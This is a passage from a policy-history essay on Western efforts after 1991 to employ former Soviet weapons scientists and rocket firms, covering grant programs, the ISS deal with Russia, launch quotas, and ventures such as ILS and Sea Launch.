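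The Ukrainian center is the closest copy of the ISTC. Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow, so in 1993 it signed a separate agreement with the United States, Canada and Sweden. Projects began in 1995, and by March 2001 donors had spent $45 million there, 72 percent of it from the United States.

### Paying people, institutes or cities

Paying scientists directly kept the money away from tax collectors and from institute directors with bills to pay. One recipient told the National Research Council that the "ISTC is not corrupt!", which she evidently thought unusual in Russia. But a director could still cut a grant holder's other pay to even out incomes among the staff, in which case part of the grant in effect went to colleagues whom no reviewer had approved.

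Paying individual scientists does little for their institute, which also has expertise to sell. At the Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg, salaries rose from 25 percent of spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. A 10 percent overhead payment won't rescue an institute in that condition, and its director may still be tempted by a foreign contract. But larger payments would have strengthened critics' argument that the West was keeping weapons institutes alive, a risk American reviewers already weighed when they chose projects.

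Under the Nuclear Cities Initiative, set up by an agreement signed in September 1998, the US Department of Energy was to help create civilian jobs in the closed cities where the scientists lived, so that Russia could shrink its weapons complex. The initiative began in Sarov, Snezhinsk and Zheleznogorsk and did not pay scientists directly. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) lists 26 projects in the first two years, which employed about 370 people. Russian officials wanted 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over several years.

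About half of those projects paid for things like medical equipment and school exchanges. They were meant to attract investors by making the city more pleasant, not to create jobs for weapons scientists. None of the industry officials GAO interviewed said such improvements would make them more likely to invest. In one of the more promising projects, a Western company planned to make kidney dialysis supplies in former weapons assembly buildings at Sarov, starting with about 150 full-time workers. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, managers later made the program depend on a few key projects, which failed. The agreement with Russia expired and the program ended in 2006.

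### Research or commercial work

A research grant can start quickly because it uses skills the scientists already have, but the income stops when the grant ends. The National Research Council acknowledged that one or two years of support would not be enough for a permanent change of career.

The ISTC tried to solve this in 1997 by starting a program that let companies pay for research through the center and share its tax exemption. More than two dozen partners had signed up by mid-1998, including 3M and Dow Chemical. But by March 2001, private firms had provided only $9.3 million of the $328.5 million that the Moscow and Ukrainian centers had received for projects. According to the Arms Control Association, more than 90 percent of the money in the Moscow center's partner program came from American government agencies, most of which wanted short-term research.

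Under IPP, the Department of Energy normally approved a project only if it had the outline of a business plan and an American industry partner, which shared the cost. The hope was that the company would eventually employ the scientists and government support could end. One of the department's national laboratories managed each project.

That tied the scientists' income to the fortunes of a company they did not control. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) describes a project to build banks of chemical compounds for industrial use. About three years in, a larger company bought the American partner and lost interest, and the project took eight years to finish. Another project, on neutralizing radioactive waste, was delayed by two years after its partner went bankrupt. Payments were also slow, with up to seven offices and organizations handling the money. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes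 GAO contacted had waited between three months and a year for payment, a serious failing in a program meant to remove financial need.

American laboratories also took a large share of the money. Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a short summary of a 1999 GAO review, reports that 63 percent of IPP's spending had stayed in the United States. Congress then limited the national laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds. The Nuclear Cities Initiative made the same mistake, spending 70 percent of its first $15.9 million in the United States. The Energy Department called these start-up costs, but a senior Russian atomic official asked what had happened to the money he had expected. IPP had spent about $309 million by 2007.

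### One funder or several

Alessi and Lehman credited the ISTC's survival to its international membership. Russians who suspected American motives found it harder to dismiss a center that also belonged to Europe, Japan and Russia. The center's legal status also helped other programs. IPP had no agreement of its own with the Russian government, so it sent payments through the science centers and an American foundation to avoid Russian tax.

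Having several funders also meant more negotiation. The Arms Control Association article argues that the State Department focused more on keeping the contributing countries in agreement than on finding the scientists most likely to spread weapons knowledge. The criticism is fair, but a program with a single funder did not necessarily choose better. The Department of Energy alone controlled IPP, and its laboratories fought over projects. Staff at the smaller ones accused the "three gorillas" (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) of favoring big projects that were unlikely to create jobs.

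The larger problem was that Washington ran too many programs at once. Except in biology, the programs' managers never made a joint list of specialists or institutes, and they could not be sure that two programs weren't paying the same person for the same work. The managers also asked separately to visit the same closed sites, and some Russians concluded that the real purpose was spying.

### Exchanges between weapons laboratories

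The laboratory exchanges started sooner than any of the grant programs. American and Soviet weapons scientists met in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests to prepare for a test ban treaty. In 1990, Viktor Mikhailov spontaneously invited visiting American scientists to Sarov, as recalled by Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos (Hecker 2017). Hecker and other laboratory directors exchanged visits with their Russian counterparts in February 1992. The next month, the Energy and State departments issued guidelines for non-weapons contracts between the laboratories, according to *National laboratory technical exchanges with institutions and laboratories*, an article in a nuclear materials journal.

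*Russian-American Collaborations* (Younger, 1993) describes how Russian scientists came to Los Alamos in November 1992 and signed an agreement on joint experiments, which both governments later approved and funded. The first experiment took place in Sarov in September 1993, almost six months before the ISTC opened. The work used very large pulses of electric power to study matter under extreme conditions. According to *Science Collaboration* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), the two laboratories later ran more than 25 joint campaigns and published over 400 papers.

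These exchanges offered difficult physics with colleagues who understood it, which a stipend could not. They suited the minority of specialists who wanted to work abroad for professional reasons. But the laboratories could not afford to support many people, and they chose partners for their scientific strength. Joint work on pulsed power could also have raised the worry that Russia would gain militarily. Hecker answered that the Russians already knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did, so the Americans needed to guard their secrets but not their science. That argument works only when the two sides are roughly equally knowledgeable.

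### Free to go on building weapons

In 1995 GAO auditors noted that ISTC grants did not necessarily employ scientists full time, and that most recipients still worked for institutes that developed weapons. Newspapers that had seen a draft of the report went further, with *The Wall Street Journal* reporting that the United States might be aiding Russian work on nuclear arms and nerve gas.

ISTC officials replied that they had set out to give scientists other work, so that fewer would sell what they knew, and had never aimed to stop all weapons research in the former Soviet Union. The National Research Council agreed, and found no evidence that ISTC money had supported military work. It even thought half-time grants were desirable, because they encouraged openness and international collaboration.

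Cost also favored part-time grants. Officials at the science centers estimated that the Soviet Union had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed. Paying 30,000 of them full-time at $21 a day would have cost about $139 million a year in wages alone. All donors had spent $328.5 million on projects at both centers over seven years. On that budget, most of the scientists would have received no grant if the grants had been full-time.

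The defenders' reply is convincing about weapons work for Russia, because a scientist who works on both Russian warheads and pipeline leaks is not passing anything to Iran by doing so. There is still the separate worry that Western pay keeps Russian weapons teams together.

The reply is much weaker against the concern about foreign clients, because a scientist could work for them in the same free hours. GAO found in 2001 that auditors could see only the records of ISTC projects, and could not tell what else scientists were doing or who else was paying them. The State Department answered that tracking scientists outside the program would be impractical, although it stayed in touch with some past and current participants.

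With IPP, Congress instead restricted who could receive money. For funds available after fiscal year 1999, it barred payments to people who were still developing chemical or biological weapons, or missiles to deliver them. It also barred funding for any scientist or institute that the secretary of energy found to have had contact about weapons of mass destruction with a country of concern. The first rule did not cover nuclear weapons, so someone still designing nuclear warheads could take IPP money. The second rule directly addressed the spread of expertise, but it depended on someone discovering the contact.

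Full-time grants would have left scientists less time to work for foreign clients, but would not have reached the people most likely to need the grants. The Arms Control Association article points out that the programs increasingly paid younger experts who expected to stay in the Russian weapons complex and so posed less risk than older colleagues who were losing their jobs.

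## Admitting Russia to the International Space Station

Grants to individual scientists could not prevent sales that the Russian government approved. The most disputed of these in the early 1990s was a contract to teach India how to build an advanced rocket engine. When sanctions failed to stop it, the United States offered Russia's space industry better business: launches of Western satellites, $400 million from NASA, and a role in the space station that NASA was planning with Europe, Japan and Canada. In exchange, Russia agreed to sell India only finished engines and to follow the MTCR's guidelines.

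### The engines for India

Glavkosmos, the trading company of the Soviet space program, signed the contract with the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) in January 1991, according to a minister's answer to the Parliament of India (1993). Glavkosmos agreed to supply two cryogenic engines, plus the technology and training India would need to make more. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which have to stay extremely cold. They get more push from each kilogram of fuel than other chemical rockets, and India wanted them for the top stage of a launcher that could put communications satellites into high orbit.

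American officials feared that India would use the know-how in missiles. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and was in a tense standoff with Pakistan. But hydrogen makes a poor missile fuel. *Russia's selfish volte face* (India Environment Portal, 1993) reported that 60 scientists, many of them American, had pointed out that crews can't keep hydrogen in a missile that is waiting to fire, and that fueling could take up to three months. No country had used a hydrogen-fueled engine in a ballistic missile.

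The United States had the stronger case under the MTCR's rules. The limits apply to satellite launchers as well as missiles, and all the members had concluded that the deal was inconsistent with the guidelines, according to the State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). The dispute tested whether Russia would keep its promise to follow the guidelines when doing so cost money.

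Russia wavered on the transfer. According to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*, President Yeltsin suspended it on April 18, 1992, Russia promised to resume it ten days later, and on May 5 a senior Russian official assured India that the contract stood. On May 11 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO. For two years neither could receive American exports that needed a license, sell to the United States or win US government contracts.

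The sanctions did not stop the deal, and they still allowed much other cooperation. A month later, Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush agreed that an American space shuttle would dock with Russia's Mir station. NASA then hired Energia, Russia's main builder of crewed spacecraft, to study how American missions could use Russian hardware.

### From Vancouver to the December invitation

Congress gave NASA $11.4 billion for its own space station between 1985 and early 1993, according to *Space Stations*, a briefing for Congress (Smith 2001), but NASA had built little hardware by then and launched none. Some of President Clinton's advisers wanted to cancel the project. In March 1993, Clinton ordered a cheaper design instead.

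On March 16 Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, and Yuri Semenov, head of Energia, wrote to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin. They suggested merging the American station with Russia's planned successor to Mir, which they said could save "billions of dollars". White House staff then took up the idea because they needed something dramatic for Clinton's first summit with Yeltsin, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001).

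The two presidents met in Vancouver on April 3 and 4. According to the National Security Archive's *Memcon Clinton Yeltsin on security issues* (1993), Yeltsin said Russia could not renege on a Soviet contract but might deliver the engines without the technology. In return, he asked Clinton to look at Russia's position in space launch. He also reportedly wanted compensation for the lost revenue, but the Americans answered that the station and launch market were incentive enough.

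Talks after the summit produced no agreement. In June the Clinton administration threatened sanctions against a wider group of Russian organizations, which would have shut Russia out of the commercial launch market. Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin postponed a visit to Washington after learning that nothing could move forward until the two sides settled the Indian sale. On June 28 Yeltsin told Clinton by telephone that the engines were "not a matter for the czars" and that experts should handle them, but he agreed to decide before the two met in Tokyo in July, according to the archive's *Clinton Yeltsin telcon* (1993).

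Negotiators reached a deal on July 15, five days after the Tokyo meeting and on the day the American deadline expired. Under the terms reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993), Russia would freeze the sale, renegotiate it without the know-how, bring its export controls into line with the MTCR and seek membership by November 1. The United States would open talks on commercial space business. The next day, NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed to study a larger Russian role in the station.

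Yeltsin's opponents were furious. Ruslan Khasbulatov, chairman of the parliament, said that scrapping the contract would be "a national disgrace", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*. Glavkosmos said it would keep fulfilling the contract until the government formally ordered it to stop. Koptev defended the agreement at a parliamentary hearing, saying that American goodwill was worth about $600 million to Russia and the Indian contract only $350 million. Yeltsin had dissolved the parliament by the time Russia officially suspended the contract, in October according to an ISRO report cited in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

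On September 2, Chernomyrdin and Vice President Al Gore signed the main accords in Washington, at the first meeting of a commission they led together. Russia put its missile export pledge into a memorandum, and the United States gave Russian rockets limited access to the commercial launch market. The two countries also agreed on a three-phase human spaceflight program. American shuttles would fly to Mir, then the two countries would join their modules into a small station, and finally the other partners would add theirs. NASA would pay $400 million over four years.

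The United States had kept its existing partners informed while it worked all this out with Russia, and it now needed their consent. The partners issued a formal invitation on December 6. Russia accepted on December 16, four days after Communists and ultranationalists did unexpectedly well in its parliamentary elections.

### What the payments were worth

Russia told the Americans that restructuring the Indian contract would cost it $400 million, and NASA's first contract with the Russian Space Agency was for the same amount. Smith reports both figures but does not call the payment compensation. NASA's payments to Russia for station work totaled about $800 million between 1994 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station*.

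| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million | Estimated value of the original Indian contract | Los Angeles Times |
| $400 million | Russia's stated cost of restructuring it | Smith |
| $600 million | Koptev's estimate of what American goodwill was worth | India Environment Portal |
| $400 million | NASA's contract with the Russian Space Agency, as agreed in 1993 | Smith |
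| $473 million | The same contract after NASA increased it in 1996 | Smith |
| $800 million | All NASA payments for station work, 1994–1998 | Congressional Research Service |

The Indian contract may have been worth much less than $350 million. An Indian press item from July 1993, reposted by Sikh Heritage Education (1993), gives the price as 2.35 billion rupees, or about $75 million at that summer's exchange rate. It is a weak source, but Flight International also put the original price at around $100 million. If these figures are closer to the truth, NASA's first contract was worth four or five times what Russia would have earned from the Indian deal.

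Russia also kept some of the Indian money, because it still sold India the engines. At one point it demanded payment in dollars instead of rupees, which doubled the price to $202 million.

NASA received services in return for its $400 million. The contract, finalized in June 1994, provided $335 million for work connected with Mir and $65 million for early work on the new station, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1994). Over the next four years, seven American astronauts lived on Mir for months at a time, and shuttles docked there nine times. The crews went through two life-threatening emergencies in 1997. The payments were partly an inducement and partly an ordinary purchase, and no one has shown how much of the money served each purpose.

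### What persuaded Russia to accept the MTCR

Access to the launch market explains the July agreement better than the station does, though some people credit the station with bringing Russia into the MTCR. At Vancouver, Yeltsin asked about launches, and commercial talks were the first thing the United States granted in July. American officials had spoken of "billions" in possible contracts, far more than NASA was offering. The threatened sanctions would have denied Russia that income.

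The station was an uncertain prospect in the summer of 1993. NASA's redesign team had just proposed three versions, and none made much use of Russian hardware beyond Soyuz capsules as lifeboats. In June the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the project, 216 to 215. Russia made its central concession in July, and the United States did not commit to a joint station until September.

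The station probably mattered more in getting Russia to carry out its promise. Market access only let Russia compete for launches, under limits set by Washington, whereas NASA's money was a fixed sum paid each year. Russia missed the November 1993 target for joining the MTCR. In April 1994 James Collins of the State Department told Congress that Russia was still moving toward membership. He also said that Russia's agreement to follow the guidelines had "established the basis" for closer work in space (Fuller, 1994, *U.S.-Russia Space Station Project Risks "Worth Taking"*). Russia joined in 1995, after NASA had begun paying.

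This interpretation rests only on the order of events, because the United States offered the station and the launches as a package while threatening sanctions, so Russia never had to choose between them. Russia had also already said it would respect the guidelines, so its commitment did not begin with the American offer. It went further by accepting the American interpretation of the guidelines in a case where that meant losing a contract, and then by becoming a member.

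### Why Washington wanted Russia in

Export restraint was one of several American motives. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), a senior official told reporters on September 2 that the missile memorandum was "at the head of the list" of what Gore and Chernomyrdin had signed. But different parts of the government wanted different things from the station, which helped the plan win support but also made it harder to judge.

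One aim of admitting Russia was to keep its engineers employed at home. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) projected that NASA would buy nearly $650 million in Russian goods and services in fiscal years 1994 to 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public funds to Russia. That was more than three times what the ISTC had committed to projects by mid-1998.

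But NASA did not direct its money to the firms most likely to sell dangerous knowledge. Energia and Khrunichev, the two Russian companies with the most at stake in the station, were already attracting Western customers. Mizin, the Russian Foreign Ministry lawyer who ranked missile firms by risk, worried about those with no foreign partners. Collins also told Congress that Russia would keep subsidizing its space program for reasons of pride and security, even if the United States shut it out. If so, many of these engineers would have kept their jobs anyway.

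Political support for Yeltsin was a stronger reason for admitting Russia in 1993 than it looks in hindsight. He was fighting for political survival when he came to Vancouver, and Clinton had promised "a strategic alliance with Russian reform". The station let Clinton give Russia money while treating it as a leading space power, which was less humiliating than ordinary aid, though Yeltsin's opponents still called the July agreement a surrender.

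Administration officials also promised savings, at first $4 billion and later $2 billion, but these estimates proved too high. According to GAO, $1.6 billion of the $2 billion was supposed to come from finishing the station 15 months early, which depended on Russia contributing hardware that NASA would otherwise have to buy. Russia then agreed to provide lifeboats only until the partners finished assembling the station, which removed $500 million of the expected savings.

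To let Russian rockets reach the station, NASA changed the angle of its planned orbit to the equator from 28.8 degrees to 51.6 degrees, which cut what a shuttle could carry there by about 13,000 pounds. GAO concluded that Russian participation would add $400 million to the station budget and at least $1.4 billion to other NASA budgets. NASA objected to counting the second amount, but in 1998 one of its senior officials conceded that Russia's partnership had added $1 billion to the cost.

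The partnership helped save the station in Congress. A year after the 216–215 vote, the project won a similar vote by more than 100. Logsdon and Millar credit Russia's entry, although the cheaper design may also have helped. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, Mark Albrecht, who had run space policy under Bush, called the plan a "radical departure" but thought the alternative may have been cancellation. So NASA had its own reasons to want the partnership to last, whatever Russia did about missile exports.

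### How the modules tied the partners together

Congress had seen the danger of relying on Russia. In a report on NASA's 1994 budget, it said that Russian participation "should enhance and not enable" the station. The station nevertheless ended up unable to operate without Russia.

The first module, Zarya, provided early power and control. NASA paid for it, and Russia built it and launched it in 1998. Russia owned Zvezda, which was launched in 2000 and contained the living quarters. Russian Progress cargo ships pushed the station back up as its orbit decayed. Soyuz capsules were the only lifeboats, and each held three people, which limited the permanent crew to three.

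In 1995 Russia tried to change its part of the plan, possibly by using Mir as a building block. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Retreat May Jettison Space Station Deal* explained that this was awkward because the station's electrical, data and structural systems ran through both countries' modules, so a major change on one side could affect the rest of the station.

NASA could not simply leave Russia out when it fell behind on Zvezda. NASA started building a backup module to control the station's orbit and moved $200 million from other programs to cover the extra costs. In 1998 it also arranged to send Russia another $60 million so that work on Zvezda could continue, formally in exchange for research time on the station.

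Dependence on Russia also weakened NASA's position as a buyer. NASA planned to pay $65 million for a single Soyuz until it discovered that Russia was selling an American investor one Soyuz, two Progress ships and 45 days on Mir for $20 million. It dropped its purchase but still had no other lifeboat.

American leverage was therefore greatest in July 1993, when Russia had no place in the station and badly wanted access to the launch market. Once the modules were in orbit, a threat to expel Russia was also a threat to abandon the station. The United States could still withhold payments, as Congress did over Russian missile aid to Iran, but by then it needed what those payments bought. Its reliance on Russia grew when the shuttle retired.

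### What India did without the technology

In the renegotiated deal, India got seven flight-ready upper stages with Russian engines, along with mock-ups for ground testing. The Indian government told parliament that Russia was honoring everything except technology transfer and training (Parliament of India, 1995). India first launched the rocket with a Russian upper stage in April 2001.

Some of the technology may have reached India anyway. Glavkosmos said in July 1993 that it had already transferred about 80 percent of it and that the Indians were "ready to produce". According to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*, Indian scientists later said they had received drawings of the engine. An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the rest of the technology.

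The American was closer to the truth. ISRO administrators had warned in 1993 that developing the engine at home would delay their program by at least seven years, according to India Environment Portal's *Indian officials optimistic*. India's own cryogenic engine first flew in April 2010, on a launch that failed, and did not succeed until January 2014. The withheld training may explain part of the delay, since drawings are a poor substitute for help from engineers who have already built a working engine.

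India's missile program did not have to wait for a cryogenic engine because it used solid fuel, which can be stored in a missile for years. In 2012 India tested the Agni-V, with a range of about 5,000 kilometers, almost two years before its own cryogenic engine put a satellite into orbit.

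## Giving missile factories commercial launch work

The accords of September 1993 also let Russia launch Western satellites, and this business soon brought in more money than the space station did. NASA paid Russia about $800 million for station work from 1994 to 1998. Wilbur Trafton, who ran Lockheed Martin's launch business, testified that a single venture had sent about $1.5 billion to Russia by July 1999 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose?*, 1999). Governments like including former rivals through commercial sales because satellite owners pay for it. But satellite owners buy launches only when they need them, and they choose a rocket for its price and reliability, without considering which factory is most likely to sell its knowledge to Iran.

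### Satellite licenses and launch quotas

Russia could fly its rockets without American permission, but its customers needed a US export license to send most commercial satellites to a foreign launch site, because American companies had built the satellites or supplied parts for them. *Space Launch Vehicles* (Smith 2004) points out that this gave the United States considerable influence over how other countries took part in the launch market.

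The United States had been limiting Chinese launches since the late 1980s, and in 1993 it did the same with Russia. American rocket makers feared that state-owned factories, which did not have to cover their costs, would undercut them. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993) therefore limited how many launches Russia could sell and how low it could price them. The main quota covered launches to geosynchronous orbit, where a communications satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

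| Date | Satellites Russia could launch to geosynchronous orbit through 2000 | Discount on Western prices that led to consultations |
|---|---|---|
| September 1993 | 9, at no more than two launches a year | More than 7.5% |
| January 1996 | 16, or up to 20 if the market grew | More than 15% |
| July 1999 | 20 | More than 15% |
| After December 31, 2000 | No limit | None |

Russia could also make three launches to low orbit for Iridium, a satellite telephone network. The United States could still refuse any individual license.

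Trafton complained that the increase to 20 should have been automatic. Catherine Novelli, a US trade official, replied that the increase depended on the world market averaging 24 launches a year, and that the average was only 21. By then any increase also depended on Russia curbing missile aid to Iran, a condition the Clinton administration had set in 1998. *Economics vs. Nonproliferation* (Zaborsky 2000) reports that Russian negotiators answered that if Washington wanted strict export controls, it would have to raise the quota to 25. Clinton granted four more launches in July 1999, just after the Russian parliament passed a new export control law.

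Ukraine got a separate agreement in 1996 that allowed up to 20 launches through 2001. Clinton ended that quota in June 2000 as a reward for Ukraine's restraint on missile exports. This conceded little, since Ukraine had never come close to the limit. Russia's quota expired at the end of 2000, although the United States was still concerned about Russian involvement in Iran's missile program, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to End Limit on Russian Space Launches* notes.

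### International Launch Services

In 1993 Lockheed formed a joint venture with Energia and Khrunichev, the maker of Russia's heavy Proton rocket, and gained the right to sell Proton launches worldwide. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and the venture became part of International Launch Services (ILS), which sold both Proton and the American Atlas.

Trafton told the senators that the venture gave a regular paycheck to 100,000 Russian engineers, scientists and technicians. That is possible, since $1.5 billion over six years comes to $2,500 a year for each of them, and the average Russian wage around 2000 was about $880 a year. Paying that wage would have left roughly two-thirds of the money for materials and other costs. But nobody at the hearing checked the number, and it is weak evidence about the spread of weapons knowledge. Schweitzer, the former ISTC director, had counted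 only about 30,000 aerospace specialists with hands-on experience of real weapons, so most of Trafton's 100,000 must have been people whom a foreign missile program had little reason to hire.

The quota worried customers long before Russia reached it. ILS had not sold a Proton launch competitively since October 1997, and the customer in that sale had insisted on a right to leave without penalty if the quota interfered. Yet *Delay In Proton Quotas Causes Problems* (Via Satellite, August 2000) reported that Russia had used only 13 of its 20 launches. Two more were planned before 2001, which would have brought the total to 15, below even the old limit of 16. The damage came from uncertainty, because a launch took about two years to arrange and customers had to sign without knowing what the rules would be when their satellite was ready.

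When the quota ended, ILS had more than 40 launches on order, according to International Launch Services' *U.S. Government Allows Quota on Russian Launches to Expire*. The company eventually counted 97 commercial Proton launches, but by then its ownership had changed. Khrunichev took a controlling stake in May 2008 (Via Satellite, 2016), and Proton had six partial or total failures between 2010 and May 2015. In April 2019 ILS came under the control of Glavkosmos (APSCC, 2019). The United States had sanctioned Glavkosmos in 1992 for selling rocket technology to India. ILS had once given an American company some influence over a Russian rocket factory, but it now belonged to the Russian side.

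### Sea Launch

Sea Launch, founded in 1995, launched satellites from a converted oil rig at the equator in the Pacific. According to Boeing (1998), Boeing held 40 percent of the venture and managed the project, Energia held 25 percent and supplied the upper stage, and the Norwegian shipbuilder Kvaerner held 20 percent and provided the vessels. Ukraine's Yuzhnoye design bureau and Yuzhmash factory held the remaining 15 percent and made the first two stages of the Zenit rocket. They had previously built the SS-18, the Soviet Union's deadliest missile. A Boeing spokesman credited the venture with about 10,000 jobs in Ukraine and Russia.

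He gave that figure while the venture was in trouble with the US government. On July 27, 1998, the State Department suspended Boeing's license to work with its partners, and up to 40 Russian and Ukrainian engineers had to leave the base in Long Beach, California. Broad (1998), in *State Dept. Halts a Pioneering Boeing-Russian Space Venture*, quotes a rocket expert who guessed that Boeing had supplied information to help fit a third stage onto the Zenit.

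A State Department official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Pay $10-Million Sea Launch Fine* (1998) that Boeing had broken the terms of its license 207 times. Congressional sources said the company had shared technical information without a government monitor in the room. Boeing agreed to a $10 million penalty, then the largest ever under the Arms Export Control Act. It could spend $2.5 million of that on a computer system to let officials track sensitive documents.

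The official said that none of the violations had damaged national security, which is plausible because the partners were already excellent rocket builders. The concern was what the partners themselves might learn, and there was no sign that anything had reached a third country. The government was nervous because newspapers had reported that spring that two American satellite companies gave China technical advice after a failed launch, and that the advice made Chinese nuclear missiles more reliable. Still, Boeing's record weakens the idea that a commercial partner can be trusted to enforce export rules. Boeing had a reason not to enforce them, because government monitors slowed the rocket's assembly.

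Sea Launch flew 36 times between March 1999 and May 2014, with three failures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), but it struggled commercially. Its vessels had to return to port after every flight, which limited it to about five launches a year. In January 2007 a Zenit exploded on the platform, and customers left during the months of repairs, according to ATO.ru's *Murky future for Sea Launch*. *Sea Launch files for Chapter 11* (2009) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 with liabilities of more than $2 billion, though other estimates were nearer $1 billion.

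An Energia subsidiary took 95 percent of the shares in July 2010, and flights resumed in September 2011, as ATO.ru's *They're back* reports. Boeing's partners had promised to cover part of its losses if the venture failed, but they refused to pay. Lit Daily's *Litigator of the Week* (2019) describes the ten-year legal fight over about $500 million. Boeing won a judgment of about $300 million against the Russian side, which later settled. It won another of $200 million against the Ukrainians, which an appeals court upheld in 2019. The venture was supposed to give Yuzhnoye legitimate income but left it $200 million in debt, whereas a grant recipient whose project fails is no worse off than before.

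The bankruptcy had already weakened the venture. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it decided to stop buying Zenit rockets from Ukraine, and the launch platform sat idle in Long Beach.

### Launching satellites on old missiles

In 1997 Russia and Ukraine formed a company called Kosmotras to sell satellite launches on surplus SS-18 missiles, which Yuzhmash converted and renamed Dnepr. RussianSpaceWeb gives a price of around $8 million a launch and lists 17 launches from 1999 to 2012, which would have earned about $136 million. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that Russia suspended the program in February 2015.

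Each launch used up a missile that could have carried ten nuclear warheads. The launches did less for employment, because the factory was converting missiles it had already built and been paid for. American makers of small rockets also objected. One Thiokol executive estimated that the surplus missiles could meet 25 years of demand for small launchers, so a large program would have taken work from the industry whose support Washington needed.

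### What a launch paid a factory

Sea Launch shows most clearly how much money a single factory received. Energomash, near Moscow, supplied the Zenit rocket's first-stage engines, which cost about $13.5 million each in 2010. The average ISTC grant in the late 1990s was $320,000. Adjusted for inflation, one engine brought in as much money as 30 of these grants, which could have employed nearly 600 scientists full-time for two and a half years. In a year with five launches, such as 2008, Energomash would have received $67.5 million at the 2010 price. The ISTC spent about $40 million a year on all its projects.

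Energomash, however, had to build an engine with its $13.5 million, and people at the company said even this price was not profitable enough. Much of the money went to metal, suppliers and production workers, whereas grant money went mainly to scientists. But an engine order kept the whole factory open, which a grant could not do, and so made the company less tempted to sign a contract with a worse customer.

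Proton launches were worth even more. In July 1999 ILS had orders worth $3.5 billion for 42 launches, an average of $83 million each. But that average includes Atlas launches, and ILS did not pass all of the Proton money to Khrunichev.

This income depended on demand for launches. Forecasts of that demand had already begun to fall by 2000, when Zaborsky cited predictions that launches to geosynchronous orbit would rise from about 30 a year to almost 100 within a decade. Iridium and two other satellite telephone companies went bankrupt, and newer satellites lasted longer, so they needed replacing less often. A government that relies on commercial orders to keep weapons engineers busy needs another plan for a slump, when foreign offers will look most attractive.

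### Whether contracts worked better than diplomacy

A contributor to Logsdon and Millar's assessment of space cooperation, describing Lockheed Martin's "pitch", suggested that contracts with the company might do more than American diplomacy or sanctions to keep Russia from helping rogue countries. Trafton had made a similar case to the Senate while asking it to help end the quota, which was hurting his sales.

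There was some evidence that commercial launch work discouraged the Russian partners from spreading missile technology. The joint venture's by-laws required them to follow nonproliferation rules. Each time the United States announced sanctions on Russian organizations, Lockheed Martin asked its partners whether they had ever dealt with them, and the partners always said no. Lockheed Martin had only their word for this, but John Holum of the State Department, who wanted to keep the quota, also had no evidence against Khrunichev or Energia. Another contributor to the assessment observed that firms left out of Western projects had often looked for riskier buyers.

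That comparison doesn't show that the contracts caused the good behavior. Western companies chose the Russian firms with the best products, and those firms already needed Iranian money least. Energomash is a better test because it had negotiated with Iraqi agents before it won its big American engine order. But it is one firm, and nobody knows what it would have done without the order.

Holum objected, telling the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he did not want some Russian companies behaving responsibly while others remained free to help Iran. He argued that only the Russian government could police them all, and that the threat to the launch business got its attention. Holum called the quota the most effective single tool the United States had. Walter Slocombe of the Defense Department would not go that far, but agreed that it had helped. The new export control law supports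 their view, although Zaborsky found in September 2000 that Russia had made little progress on ending its cooperation with Iran.

Contracts and diplomacy also depended on each other. Lockheed Martin could sell Proton launches only because the two governments had made a deal. Its partners had reason to be careful because Washington could take the business away. Trafton warned that if the venture collapsed, Khrunichev would probably join a French company that cared less about missile exports. He may have been right about the French company, but most of the satellites would still have needed an American license.

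The biggest limit on the commercial approach was how few firms it could reach. The Russian Space Agency supervised 104 facilities. Khrunichev, Energia and Energomash had products that Western companies wanted, and they passed some of the work on to suppliers. A factory that made missile gyroscopes or an institute that studied guidance had nothing to sell directly to satellite owners, but its expertise might have been very useful to Iran.

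## Hiring through corporate research centers, in Russia and in China

Launch contracts went to firms that already had a rocket to sell, but Western companies could also hire specialists for their skills alone and employ them where they lived. In 1992 the American computer maker Sun Microsystems did this with engineers who had designed supercomputers for the Soviet military. Six years later Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing. Both companies wanted talent and were not trying to stop the spread of weapons knowledge, so they hired the best people they could find, who were not necessarily the people a government would have worried about most.

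### Sun and the Elbrus team

Boris Babayan was a principal designer of the Elbrus supercomputers at the Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow. *The Elbrus-2* (Bochannek, 2013) reports that the designers had missile defense, atomic energy and weapons design in mind, and that most of the machines went to military users. Bomb designers use supercomputers to model nuclear explosions, although an Elbrus engineer could not build a bomb. The state stopped funding the team's research in 1991, according to the Computer History Museum's *Babayan, Boris oral history* (2012).

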